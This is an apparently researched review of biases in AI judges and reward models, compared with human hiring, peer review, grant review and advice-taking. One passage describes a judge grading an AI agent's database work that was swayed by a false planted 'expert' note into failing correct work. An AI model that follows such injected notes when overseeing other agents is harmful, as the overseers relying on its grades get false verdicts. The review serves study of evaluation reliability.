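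Answers from a judge's own family were more predictable to that judge, with an average perplexity of about 2, versus about 4 for other families' answers. When Awuni and colleagues added predictability to their statistical model, the family effect fell by 61% but remained significant. Predictability may not cause that share of the effect, because a judge might find clear writing both easier to predict and better. A separate measure of similarity in meaning and style predicted nothing, but it would have missed habits such as using lists or hedging. The study therefore links the preference to predictable text but doesn't identify which features of the text matter.

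### Models that make the same mistakes

Two models can also resemble each other in the answers they reach. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure of this similarity called CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement). Like Cohen's kappa, it discounts the agreement expected by chance. Observed agreement is the probability that the two models choose the same option, averaged over all questions. Expected agreement is the agreement between two independent models with the same accuracies. For example, if two independent models each get half of a set of four-option questions right, both are right on 25% of questions and both pick the same wrong option on 8.3% (0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 3), so their expected agreement is 33.3%. If the observed agreement between two models with those accuracies is 60%, their CAPA is (0.6 − 0.333)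 / (1 − 0.333) = 0.4.

Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers by 39 models to questions from MMLU-Pro, without a reference answer. They measured how similar each judge was to each model separately, using multiple-choice versions of the same 8,707 questions. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this could reflect accuracy, because accurate models resemble accurate judges. After they controlled for the accuracy of the models being judged, the correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65, and all nine remained significant. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On the multiple-choice versions, however, the Llama model was more accurate (51% against 41%).

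The paper compares this to interviewers who favour candidates like themselves. Answer agreement is a simpler explanation, because the questions have right answers and the similarity measure counts how often two models choose the same answers. The result is good evidence that answer agreement extends to models outside the judge's family, but we can learn little from it about similarity bias. Goel and colleagues also found that the mistakes of more capable models are becoming more alike, which would make answer agreement more common.

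### Do rubrics remove the preference?

A rubric seems to leave less room for taste, because the judge only decides whether an answer meets each criterion. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested this with twelve models that both wrote and judged answers. They measured how often a judge wrongly passed an answer on criteria it failed. They then divided the judge's error rate on its own answers by its error rate on unrelated models' answers, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

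The table shows six of the judges. LiveCodeBench is a programming benchmark whose criteria were tests that a program had to pass. HealthBench has 5,000 medical conversations with human-written criteria. The last column shows how many points out of 100 each judge added to its own HealthBench score, after adjusting for how strict the judge was in general.

| Judge | Ratio, LiveCodeBench | Ratio, HealthBench | Points added to its own HealthBench score |
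|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 1.54 | +4.6 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 5.97 | 1.00 | −1.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 0.93 | +1.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.54 | 1.16 | +10.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 0.71 | −0.2 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.83 | 1.12 | +0.2 |

GPT-5's ratio of 20 is less dramatic than it looks because it compares two small error rates. GPT-5's verdicts on code were 97% accurate, so it rarely passed anyone's faulty program. Pombal and colleagues also compared programs that were about equally hard to judge, and GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups. But they measured difficulty by the average accuracy of all twelve judges, which cannot account for a mistake that only GPT-5 makes, both when writing a program and when judging it.

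HealthBench provides more evidence about style, because many of its criteria call for judgment. Self-preference was stronger on criteria about communication and emergency referrals than on criteria about accuracy, as one would expect if judges follow their own tastes where the criteria allow it. However, the judges were compared against a majority vote of five large judges, so GPT-5's extra 4.6 points may partly reflect a different view of good medical advice.

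The researchers also tested the perplexity explanation. Among the answers that a judge found most predictable, the ratio was still 1.48 on LiveCodeBench, so predictability did not explain the preference there. On HealthBench it was 1.03, but the nine judges in this test had already shown little self-preference on that benchmark. The researchers then asked each judge whether it had written a given answer. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for the judge's own answers that it recognised and 0.72 for those it didn't. This fits the link that Panickssery and colleagues found between recognition and self-preference, and it is evidence against the conclusion that only familiarity matters.

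### A shared idea of a good answer

Judges can also differ in what they value. *JudgeProfile* (2026) compared 21 judges' ratings of particular attributes of two responses with their choices of overall winner. On average, two judges that chose the same winner agreed on 91.9% of the attribute ratings. Two that chose different winners still agreed on 85.9%, so the judges mostly noticed the same qualities but gave them different weight. These figures exclude two judges whose attribute ratings depended heavily on the order of the responses.

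A model that prioritizes careful caveats will probably both write them and reward them in other answers. Such priorities could bias a judge toward answers similar to its own, even if it can't tell who wrote them.

Judges from different developers may also share an idea of the ideal assistant. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) gave 25 models a questionnaire about their own behaviour. Three judges, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then rated 2,500 of the models' replies, and 151 people rated a sample of those replies. One of the five traits measured was responsiveness, which covers how well a model adapts to the user, structures its replies and engages with the request. On this trait, the models' self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings, but at only 0.18 with the human ratings.

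No judge rated models from its own developer, so ordinary self-preference cannot explain the difference. Length and formatting did not explain it either. Models may pick up a helpful-assistant style in training, describe themselves in those terms, and rate other models higher for sharing it. But the difference appeared on only one trait, and it was barely significant (p = 0.04) with no correction for testing several traits. Contreras calls the pattern suggestive. Judges and humans differed more clearly on verbosity, where the judges' ratings had a correlation of 0.87 with word count and the human ratings 0.44.

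### Values and political leanings

Developers usually build a reward model by training an existing language model on human preferences. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that some of the original model's values survive this training. They studied ten reward models based on Llama or Gemma, using 54 variations on prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" For each prompt, they had the reward model score every token in its vocabulary as a possible reply.

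Reward models based on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those based on Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love". The difference was medium-sized (0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations). In one earlier comparison of two reward models from the same developer with the same preference data, the Llama-based model still scored variations of "Freedom" highest, yet the Gemma-based model scored variations of "Love" highest.

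Christian and colleagues found the same split in the probabilities that the original models gave these words before preference training. They then trained their own reward models on identical data for both families. With 77,000 human preferences, the gap narrowed early in training but never closed. Reducing it substantially took roughly 100,000 preferences, and even then a reward model based on Qwen differed from the other two.

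The reward models gave higher scores to words that their original models were already more likely to use, which connects their values with familiarity. A one-word reply contains no argument and almost no style, so the preference must be for the idea or the word itself. The experiment does not show how much this preference matters in a full answer, where accuracy and clarity also affect the score.

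Reward models have shown political leanings too. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) compared reward models' scores for left-leaning and right-leaning political statements. Nearly all the models favoured the left-leaning statements overall, including those trained to score truthfulness. The direction varied by topic, with left-leaning statements scoring higher on climate, energy and labour unions, and right-leaning ones scoring higher on tax.

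A judge and the models it grades may well share such views. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared 32 models with US Supreme Court justices by asking the models how they would have voted in 1,749 cases. All 32 were to the left of the moderate conservatives John Roberts and Anthony Kennedy, and they were closer together than the justices were. If most AI judges lean the same way, comparing them with each other will reveal little of their shared bias.

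### Agreement with an argument's conclusion

A judge's political leaning does not necessarily affect how it grades an argument. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), three judges placed sample answers on a political scale, with positive scores for the left. On average, they gave a left-leaning answer 50.1, a right-leaning one −62.3 and a balanced one 15.5. They therefore placed the balanced answer slightly left of centre, but they were rating only the answers' political position, not their quality.

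In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing whether a judge's opinions affect its grades. They collected questions that divide people, such as moral dilemmas and matters of taste, and asked five models to agree, disagree or call the question debatable. The same models then judged pairs of short essays that argued for opposite sides. All five took sides more often as judges than they had when answering.

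A judge that takes a side could prefer that side's conclusion, or could only think its essay is better. When Radharapu and colleagues read the judges' explanations, they found that reasoning and presentation mattered more than the position taken. When they replaced the essays with one-word answers such as "yes" and "no", GPT-4o gave both very low scores and did not favour the answer it agreed with. But how often a judge declared a tie after a debate depended mainly on the judge and hardly at all on which models had argued. The researchers interpret this as a judge keeping to its own position, but the rate of ties does not show which side the judge favoured.

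One result suggests that AI judges don't always favor opinions they share. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), models argued both for and against beliefs they had stated earlier. An AI judge rated the arguments against the debaters' beliefs as clearer, more relevant and better supported. If the judge shared those beliefs, it was rewarding arguments it disagreed with. It plausibly did share them, since models' political views cluster closely, but the study recorded only the debaters' beliefs.

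Judges may also be poor at recognising strong arguments. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) reused arguments that earlier researchers had classed as strong or weak. On drilling, only o3-mini and Mistral 4 Small gave ratings that matched those labels. On the DREAM Act, a US immigration bill, only Gemini 2.0 Flash did. Opinion could be influencing these unreliable ratings, but they could also be noise.

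### What a self-written essay might add

Judges showed these preferences without first writing their own answers. Solve-first grading could strengthen them, because text tends to be more predictable to a language model when the prompt already contains something similar. With the judge's own essay in the prompt, a candidate answer that used the same structure or phrases would have a lower perplexity, and it would get a higher mark if the judge favors predictable text.

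The gain could also be small, because a judge's essay is close to what it would have expected anyway, so similar candidates already have a low perplexity without that essay in the prompt. On divisive questions, writing an answer first might even make the judge less partisan. The models in the experiment by Radharapu and colleagues often called a question debatable and then took a side when judging. A judge with its own balanced answer in the prompt might take sides less often, but it might also mark down any essay that takes a position.

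The closest test of how references affect self-preference on open-ended work used image captions. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write captions for 4,500 images and score one another's captions, once with human-written captions as references and once without. All twelve favoured their own captions in both conditions, even after the researchers adjusted for caption quality and each judge's strictness, so human-written references did not remove the preference. The experiment did not test references written by the judges themselves. Krumdick and colleagues did, but their questions had definite answers, so their results don't show whether the judges favoured a familiar style or a matching conclusion.

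A judge's verdict can also change because of something in the prompt that it has good reason to reject. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes two judges that checked whether an AI agent had moved 200 rows of data into a new database. Both confirmed that all 200 had arrived, but one had also seen a false note, supposedly from an expert, saying that the work had problems. That judge gave a score of 0.70 and failed the work, while the other gave 0.99. An essay written by the judge itself doesn't have an expert's authority or contain a verdict on the answer being graded, so any preference it caused for answers with similar style or opinions would have to come from the resemblance alone.

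## What do hiring and peer review show about evaluators who favour people and work like themselves?

People who choose job candidates or judge research often favour those who resemble them, and some do so openly. However, in one randomised experiment, reviewers gave lower scores to proposals near their own field. Reviewers who work in an applicant's field are also better at telling strong proposals from weak ones. AI models that screen CVs strongly prefer their own text to text written by people, but this may mostly reflect a preference for AI writing in general.

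### Hiring for fit

Rivera (2012), in *Hiring as Cultural Matching*, studied how elite law firms, investment banks and consultancies in the United States choose new recruits. She interviewed 120 people involved in hiring, 40 from each industry. She also spent nine months in one firm's recruiting department, where she talked to interviewers about the candidates and attended the meetings where the firm decided whom to hire. She couldn't watch the interviews.

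When she asked evaluators to rank their criteria for job interviews, 30 of the 40 in law put "fit" first, as did 26 of the 40 in banking and 16 of the 40 in consulting. By fit they mostly meant that a candidate's hobbies, background and manner resembled those of the firm's staff. They treated skill with clients as a separate quality. Their usual reason was that they would spend long nights and weekends with the people they hired. About four fifths used some version of an "airplane test", asking themselves whether they would enjoy being stranded at an airport with the candidate.

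Interview format explains the differences between industries better than the social demands of the job do. Law firms put the most weight on fit, even though new lawyers do the least teamwork and have the least contact with clients. Law firms relied on informal conversation, banks added some basic questions about finance, and consultancies gave candidates a business problem to work through for 20 to 30 minutes. Consultancies rejected candidates who failed the problem badly, however well they fitted in, but fit often decided the outcome among those who did reasonably well.

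Similarity also changed what evaluators counted as merit. The head of recruiting at a bank told Rivera, "You are basically hiring yourself." Evaluators who had earned high grades tended to value grades, and those who hadn't tended to discount them. One consultant, a former college athlete, picked the two athletes from a set of invented CVs over candidates with higher grades, more prestigious universities and relevant work experience. A consulting director said that colleagues who were quick at arithmetic wanted to hire people like themselves, as did colleagues who worked by intuition.

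Some interviewers collected less evidence about candidates they liked. One banker admitted that when he got on well with a candidate, he skipped the numerical questions so he would not see them struggle, which let him report that the interview had gone well.

But evaluators could know more about candidates who resembled them. A banker who had studied at Yale knew that its degree in ethics, politics and economics was one of the most demanding there, but expected others to assume it was easy. His high rating of a candidate with that degree may have been fairer than a lower rating from someone who didn't know the program.

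This evidence comes mainly from what evaluators told Rivera, so it can't establish how much similarity raised anyone's chances. She used invented CVs to start conversations, and they differed in too many ways to serve as an experiment. Still, two evaluators reached opposite verdicts on one invented candidate, "Blake", because of his sports. A hiring manager at a law firm that saw itself as rough and tumble rejected him because he rowed and played lacrosse and squash, while a manager at a more genteel bank chose him because his lacrosse would help him get on with the traders.

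Shared sex or race predicts hiring decisions less reliably. Rivera cites work by Huffcutt (2011) in which the effects were sometimes positive, sometimes negative and sometimes absent. Most interviewers at the firm she observed were white or male, but it hired women and ethnic minority applicants at higher rates than white and male applicants.

### How choosing similar people could narrow an organisation

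In 1987, the psychologist Benjamin Schneider proposed that organisations grow more uniform through attraction, selection and attrition. People apply to organisations whose members seem like them. The organisations hire the applicants who fit, and recruits leave if they turn out not to fit. The people who remain attract and choose the next recruits, so variety could shrink further with each round of hiring.

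Rivera describes all three processes. At a recruitment event, a managing partner promised students a "lifelong network of close friends" at the firm. Evaluators then selected for fit. Most recruits left within four years, and evaluators also hoped that selecting for fit would reduce departures because they expected similar people to stay longer. One law firm's hiring manager proudly repeated a recruit's remark that the new arrivals all had the same personality.

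Rivera did not measure firms' staff over time, so none of this shows that each firm's staff became more alike. Her interviews also suggest two ways variety can survive. Some firms were sporty, others intellectual or "scrappy", so each firm could hire a narrower range of people while the industry as a whole stayed varied. Evaluators within a firm also differed. One banker who considered himself different from his colleagues fought for a shy candidate whom others might have passed over, and the candidate got the job.

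Evaluators who each favour people like themselves may still hire a varied group if the evaluators themselves are varied. That variety is absent when one AI judge grades every answer, and reduced when several judges share the same preferences. Whether repeated training on such grades narrows a model's outputs is a separate question, because training changes a model differently from how hiring changes a workforce.

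### Reviewers who meet an unwelcome result

Academic evaluation is closer to an AI judge's task than hiring is, because academic evaluators judge a piece of work. Rivera cites the sociologist Michèle Lamont (2009), who found that scholars awarding prestigious fellowships were more likely to recommend proposals on topics close to their own research. Rivera writes that such evaluators favour similar people without noticing, whereas the evaluators she interviewed often used themselves as the standard on purpose.

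In *Publication Prejudices*, Mahoney (1977) tested by experiment whether referees favour papers whose conclusions they agree with, as distinct from papers on topics they prefer. He sent a short paper to 75 referees from the reviewer list of a journal that promoted behaviourist psychology, and 67 returned reviews. The paper described an invented experiment on whether rewarding children for an activity makes them less interested in it once the rewards stop. Critics of behaviourism said it did, and behaviourists strongly denied it.

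All referees read the same introduction and methods. One group saw results that supported the behaviourist view. For a second group, Mahoney swapped the labels on two curves so that the same figures supported the critics. A third group saw no results. Two more groups saw ambiguous results with a discussion that interpreted them as either for or against the behaviourist view.

The table gives average ratings on a scale from 0 to 6. The last row concerns an error that Mahoney made by accident in the paper, where eight children were divided equally into three groups, which is impossible.

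| | Results for referee's view | Results against | No results | Ambiguous, discussion for | Ambiguous, discussion against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | 4.2 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Scientific contribution | 4.3 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Recommendation | 3.2 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Noticed the error | 25% | 71% | 36% | 54% | 29% |

Referees rated identical methods 1.8 points lower when the results went against their presumed view. Their recommendations also fell, from between major and minor revisions to between rejection and major revisions. Recommendations in the group without results were about the same as those for results that matched that view, so the referees seem to have penalised disagreement more than they rewarded agreement.

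One possible reason for this is that people look harder for faults in work whose conclusion they dislike. Only 3 of the 12 referees who read welcome results noticed the accidental error, compared with 10 of the 14 who read unwelcome ones. However, the groups are small, and the two groups given ambiguous results showed the opposite pattern, with more referees noticing the error when the discussion supported their view. The effect on ratings is therefore better established than the effect on scrutiny.

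The discussion made little difference to the ratings of ambiguous papers either. Referees rejected most of these whichever side the author took, so this experiment gives no sign that referees will overlook weak evidence because they agree with the conclusion.

Mahoney inferred the referees' beliefs from the journal they reviewed for, without asking them. Another possible explanation is that reviewers prefer positive findings. *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a note from the European Association of Science Editors (EASE), summarises a trial with 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals. Some read a version of a study that reported a positive finding, and others read a version that reported no difference. Reviewers were more likely to recommend the positive version, gave its methods higher scores and found fewer errors in it.

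A preference for positive findings could explain why Mahoney's referees disliked ambiguous results. It explains less well why they rated the two clear results differently, because both papers reported a difference of the same size and only its direction changed. A behaviourist might still see one direction as a success and the other as a failure.

The referees also agreed with each other far less than they expected. They predicted an agreement of 0.69 on the quality of the methods, where 1 would be perfect, but reached only 0.03. On the final recommendation, they predicted 0.72 and reached 0.30. When individual verdicts vary this much, measuring a bias takes many reviews of comparable work.

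### Better informed and more favourable

Mahoney could hold the quality of the work constant because he had invented it. Reviewers of real grant applications may favour work close to their own because they like it or because they can see how good it is. The economist Danielle Li separated these two effects in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), which studied decisions by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. She found that reviewers were both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area.

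Li (2013), in *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, a draft of the same study, starts from a simple model. A reviewer advises a committee on an application whose true quality, Q, nobody can observe directly. The committee could get a value of U by spending the money elsewhere. An honest reviewer therefore recommends an application if

expected Q > U

If the application is in the reviewer's own area, the reviewer gains an extra personal benefit, B, when it receives funding, and recommends it if

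expected Q > U − B

Suppose U, the expected quality above which a reviewer recommends work from other areas, is 6, and B, the amount by which they lower that bar for their own area, is 1. They then recommend work in their own area if they expect its quality to exceed 5. They also estimate quality more accurately in their own area. This accuracy helps excellent applications, which an outsider might have underrated, and hurts poor ones, which an outsider might have overrated, whereas bias helps both. Comparing how strong and weak applications fare can therefore separate the two effects.

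In this model the committee knows about the bias and can respond to it. If the bias B is too large, the reviewer's advice becomes worthless, and the committee stops funding applications in that reviewer's area. A training loop that turns a judge's verdicts directly into rewards lacks this protection.

Li linked almost 100,000 grant applications to the committees that assessed them. She counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. She measured each application's quality by later citations to publications that matched it. She could do this for rejected applications too, because scientists seeking these large grants had often nearly finished the research and published it anyway. She counted only articles that appeared too soon for the grant money to have affected them.

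A direct comparison would still mislead, since reviewers tend to cite good scientists. Li got around this by using the makeup of NIH committees, each of which has 15 to 30 "permanent" members, who serve for four years, and 10 to 20 temporary ones. The two groups are similarly qualified, but the permanent members have more influence. She compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of members, but by different numbers of permanent members. For instance, two applicants might each have been cited by two members, both permanent for the first applicant but only one permanent for the second. If the applicants are equally good on average, any difference in their success comes from having a more influential person close to their work.

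According to the draft, each additional permanent member close to the applicant raised the chance of funding by 3.1 percent, about as much as improving the application's quality by a quarter of a standard deviation. Committees were also better at identifying good work when a permanent member was close to it, with the relevant correlation over 50 percent higher, according to the draft.

The better information slightly outweighed the bias. The draft estimates that if committees had treated applicants close to influential members like unrelated applicants, the quality of the research they funded would have fallen by 2–3%. *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), the American Economic Association's summary of the published article, puts the loss from excluding closely linked reviewers at around 3%. In the published abstract, Li states only that the benefits "weakly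 dominate" the costs, meaning they are at least as large.

The bias may still do harm despite the favourable average. The American Economic Association reports Li's concern that a field resembling a closed club may put off students from minorities or rural institutions. Students who are put off never apply, so a calculation based on the applications the NIH received cannot count them.

Her measure of quality is also limited because citations come from other scientists, who may share the reviewers' interests. If work on a fashionable topic attracts both favourable reviewers and extra citations, some shared taste will look like good judgment. The same problem arises when researchers check an AI judge against a panel of other AI judges.

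### Closer experts, lower scores

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, found that closeness had the opposite effect on scores. They persuaded a leading US medical school to change how it awarded seed grants for research on hormone-related disease. The school received 150 short proposals, each by a single scientist. The researchers recruited 142 of the school's faculty as evaluators, some of whom had published on the disease, and randomly assigned 15 proposals to each, which produced 2,130 scores from 1 to 10. Evaluators did not know who had written the proposals or who else was scoring them, and applicants did not know who the evaluators were.

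A specialist librarian labelled each proposal with standard medical keywords, about 12 on average. Boudreau and colleagues compared these with the keywords on the evaluator's own publications and ranked all the pairs from closest to most distant. They then estimated

score = β × distance + proposal effect + evaluator effect + error

The proposal effect removes anything that raises or lowers a proposal's score with every evaluator, and the evaluator effect removes each evaluator's general strictness. With both removed, we can test whether the same proposal gets a different score from an evaluator who is closer to it. Awuni and colleagues took the same approach with AI judges when they kept the answers fixed and changed the judge.

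The most distant evaluators scored a proposal 0.86 points higher than the closest ones, with a standard error of 0.33. That gap is large, about half of the 1.7-point standard deviation that remained after the researchers removed proposal and evaluator effects. Scores rose linearly with distance, with no jump for the closest pairs, and nearly every evaluator showed this pattern.

Boudreau and colleagues suggest that experts see more in a proposal than outsiders do, and that much of what they see is problems. Anyone can recognise merits such as an important goal, but a flaw in the method may be visible only to someone who has used it. Self-interest explains the data less well, because reviewers who feared competition should have been especially hard on novel proposals close to their own work, and the researchers found no such pattern.

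The experiment had no independent measure of quality, so it can't show directly whether the experts were right to be stricter. Ranking proposals by the closest evaluators' scores moved them by an average of about 32 places out of 150. Some of that movement must be chance, because a few scores are noisier than an average of 14 scores. When the researchers corrected for individual evaluators' habits, the experts' ranking of the best proposals differed even more from the wider group's. The researchers take this as a sign that experts notice subtle differences between strong proposals.

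Closeness may have helped applicants at the NIH but hurt them here because the review procedures differed. Boudreau and colleagues point out that NIH reviewers know who the applicants are and discuss them in a meeting, while their own evaluators worked alone and did not see applicants' names. The hiring evidence suggests that the meeting could matter a great deal, because it lets reviewers argue for an applicant, which those who score alone cannot do. Rivera found that candidates needed a champion willing to argue for them, and that shared interests were among the strongest reasons to become one.

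The two studies also measured closeness differently. A reviewer who has cited an applicant probably respects their work and may know them. A reviewer whose work shares keywords with a proposal may have no connection with its author and may disagree with all of it. Neither measure shows whether the reviewer would have reached the same conclusion as the applicant.

Boudreau and colleagues also used the experiment to study how evaluators scored unfamiliar work. They compared proposals using the 689 scores for which they had enough information about the applicant. They measured novelty by the share of a proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the medical literature. After adjusting for the applicant's record, the topic and the presentation, they found that the most novel proposals scored 2.67 points lower than the least novel. The most novel fifth accounted for most of the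 penalty, and a little novelty raised scores.

Close and distant evaluators penalised novelty about equally, so recruiting a wider range of evaluators would not have removed the penalty. If reviewers everywhere behave this way, unusual research will lose out even where nobody favours their own field. However, the researchers could not assign novelty at random, so the most unusual proposals may really have been less promising.

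### AI models that screen CVs

A language model that screens CVs may be judging its own writing, because applicants use the same models to write. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) studied this using 2,245 CVs from 24 occupations, all written by people before language models became common. Nine models, from the small Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4o, each wrote a new opening summary for every CV based on the rest of the document. Each model was then shown only pairs of summaries for the same candidate and chose the stronger one in each pair. The researchers kept the generated summaries within the usual length of the human ones.

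Bias here is the difference between how often a judge chose its own summary and how often it chose the other. It is 0 for a judge with no preference and 100 points for one that always picks its own. When the other summary was written by a human, eight of the nine models had a bias of 26 to 98 points.

Part of this could reflect better writing. Xu and colleagues adjusted for measurable features such as length, tone, grammar and similarity to the rest of the CV. The larger models still had biases of 67 to 82 points, while Mistral-7B's fell to 28. GPT-4o had the largest bias, at 82 points, which means it would choose its own summary about 91 times in 100 when the measured features were equal.

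Such features can't capture everything that makes a summary good, so the researchers also asked people to compare pairs for three of the models. Each model consistently picked its own summary, even when the human raters preferred the one written by a person. This is stronger evidence than the statistical adjustment, though it rests on only three raters for each model, with 30 pairs each.

The experiment still doesn't show that the models favoured their own work as such, because it lacks a control like the one Roytburg and colleagues used. No judge compared a human-written summary with one by a model other than itself. If GPT-4o also chose DeepSeek's summaries over human ones 91 times in 100, its preference would be for AI writing in general.

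For each comparison between two models, the table shows how often each judge chose the first-named model's summary. These rates are calculated from the differences Xu and colleagues report before adjusting for quality.

| Pair of summaries | First model judging | Second model judging |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o | 64% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B | 85% | 53% |
| GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B | 73% | 49% |

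If judges favoured their own work, the first column of percentages should be higher than the second. It is lower in the first row, where GPT-4o chose DeepSeek's summaries over its own slightly more often than DeepSeek did. The other two rows fit self-preference, but in both, Llama chose each side about half the time. It may simply have found little difference between summaries that the other two judges could tell apart.

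After the researchers adjusted for the measured features, DeepSeek-V3 still had a bias of 15.5 points against Llama and 12 against GPT-4o, while the other two models showed no consistent preference for their own summaries. With human ratings as the standard of quality, none of the biases between models was statistically significant, but the samples were too small to rule out sizeable effects. For Llama against GPT-4o, the estimate was 13 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −22 to 47.

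Applicants often ask a model to polish a summary they have already written. Xu and colleagues repeated the experiment with polished versions of the human summaries. The preference for these versions over the originals was generally smaller but still exceeded 90 points for some models.

They also simulated shortlisting, with a judge choosing four of ten CVs in each round. Five CVs were candidates' original versions, and five had summaries written by the judge. An unbiased judge would pick two of each on average. Applicants with the judge's own summaries were between 23% and 60% more likely to be shortlisted, depending on the occupation. The gap was widest in business jobs such as sales and accounting, and narrowest in fields such as agriculture.

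Xu and colleagues present this as an advantage for applicants who use the same model as the employer. But no other model's summaries were in the pool, so an applicant who used a different model might have done nearly as well. The researchers also warn that one model's style could become entrenched over repeated rounds of hiring, which resembles Schneider's prediction about organisations. Their simulation didn't test this, because each round started with new candidates.

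The experiment used models from 2024 or earlier, and none of them wrote a reference answer before judging. It is therefore better evidence about what judges prefer when they read AI text than about solve-first grading.

### What carries over to solve-first grading

Rivera's interviewers behaved most like solve-first judges when they had no other standard to use. One consultant gave a candidate a high score for her interest in the firm because her reasons matched his own. An equally keen candidate with different reasons would presumably have scored lower. A judge that compares an essay with its own can make the same mistake, and is more likely to do so when there is no checkable task to offset it, unlike in the consulting interviews.

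The NIH evidence applies less fully to model judges. It shows that an evaluator can be both more accurate about familiar work and unfairly generous to it, so measuring only one of these effects is misleading. But a close reviewer at the NIH brings knowledge that the rest of the committee lacks, whereas a model judge that solves a question first uses only what it can already work out.

Blind evaluators who score alone, as in the experiment by Boudreau and colleagues, are closer to an AI judge's position. Their strictness suggests that a judge might find more faults in every answer after working through the question. If it marked all answers down equally, a training method that uses only their order would be unaffected. Strictness would do harm if it fell mainly on answers unlike the judge's own. Mahoney's referees did something like this when they marked down identical methods because of the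 results. Researchers could test AI judges for this by placing the same minor slip in two answers, one that agrees with the judge's solution and one that doesn't, and counting how often the judge notices it in each.

The motives behind human favouritism are what carries over least to AI judges. Interviewers wanted colleagues they would enjoy working with late at night, and NIH reviewers can gain when their own field receives funding. Neither motive applies to a language model that grades answers. The size of a human bias is therefore a poor guide to the size of an AI judge's bias, even where the two look alike.

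The human evaluators in these studies also brought preferences formed over years. Mahoney's referees had not run the experiment before reading the paper, and the NIH reviewers had not drafted a rival proposal for the same grant. The studies show how evaluators treat work that resembles their long-held interests or beliefs, but not whether writing their own answer a few minutes earlier changes their verdict. Experiments on advice come closer to testing this, because participants commit to their own answer before they see someone else's.

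## Do people judge other answers worse after committing to their own?

People who have a view of their own usually give other people's answers too little weight. This seems to happen whether or not anyone asks them to state their view first. Forming a view first can also protect them against a single piece of bad advice. Most of the evidence comes from numerical estimates, such as dates and calories, and not from marking written answers.

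### The judge-advisor experiment

Psychologists study this question with judge-advisor experiments, in which a person, the "judge", estimates a quantity, sees someone else's estimate, and may then revise their own. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked 30 students for the dates of 15 historical events. Each student then saw their own estimate beside one drawn at random from 50 earlier answers by other students. Students earned a bonus for each final estimate with a smaller error than average, so they had a reason to use the advice well.

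The usual measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance to the advice that the participant moves:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|

The weight is 0 for someone who ignores the advice and 1 for someone who adopts it. In Yaniv's sample question about when the Suez Canal opened, the student's first estimate is 1905 and the adviser's is 1830. If the student revises to 1885, the weight is 20/75, or 0.27. The canal opened in 1869, so the revision reduces the student's error from 36 years to 16, but the midpoint between the two estimates would have been less than two years off.

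The midpoint won't always do so well, but it is the best policy when the two estimates are equally accurate on average and their errors are independent. Yaniv's advisers were students like the participants, so giving their advice a weight near 0.5 would have made sense. The average weight was 0.27, and 28 of the 30 students gave advice a weight below 0.5. Students who knew more gave advice less weight, and advice far from a student's first estimate received less weight than advice close to it.

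*Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) had already reported this preference for one's own estimate. Participants could tell good advice from poor but discounted both. Advisers also lost a good reputation more easily than they gained one.

Later research has confirmed the tendency but suggests it is milder. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2023), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, combined 129 datasets covering 17,296 people and found an average weight of advice of 0.39, or 0.48 when participants had reason to think the advice was good. Some studies with low weights appear to have gone unpublished, so the true average may be lower.

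A person who moved 39% of the way toward the advice every time would lose very little accuracy compared with averaging. When two estimates are equally accurate and independent, averaging them cuts the typical error by 29%. A constant weight of 0.39 on the advice cuts it by 28%, and a constant weight of 0.27 cuts it by 22%. People lose more than this in practice because they are inconsistent. They often ignore the advice entirely, which an average weight doesn't show.

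People can give their own judgments too much weight even when they know how good the adviser is. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) had 89 people judge the direction of moving dots with help from seven artificial advisers. In the second of their two experiments, they told participants how accurate both they and the adviser were. Participants still relied on their own judgments more than they should have to make the best use of this information, and they fell furthest short of that best use when the adviser was good.

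### Does it matter whether people write their answer down?

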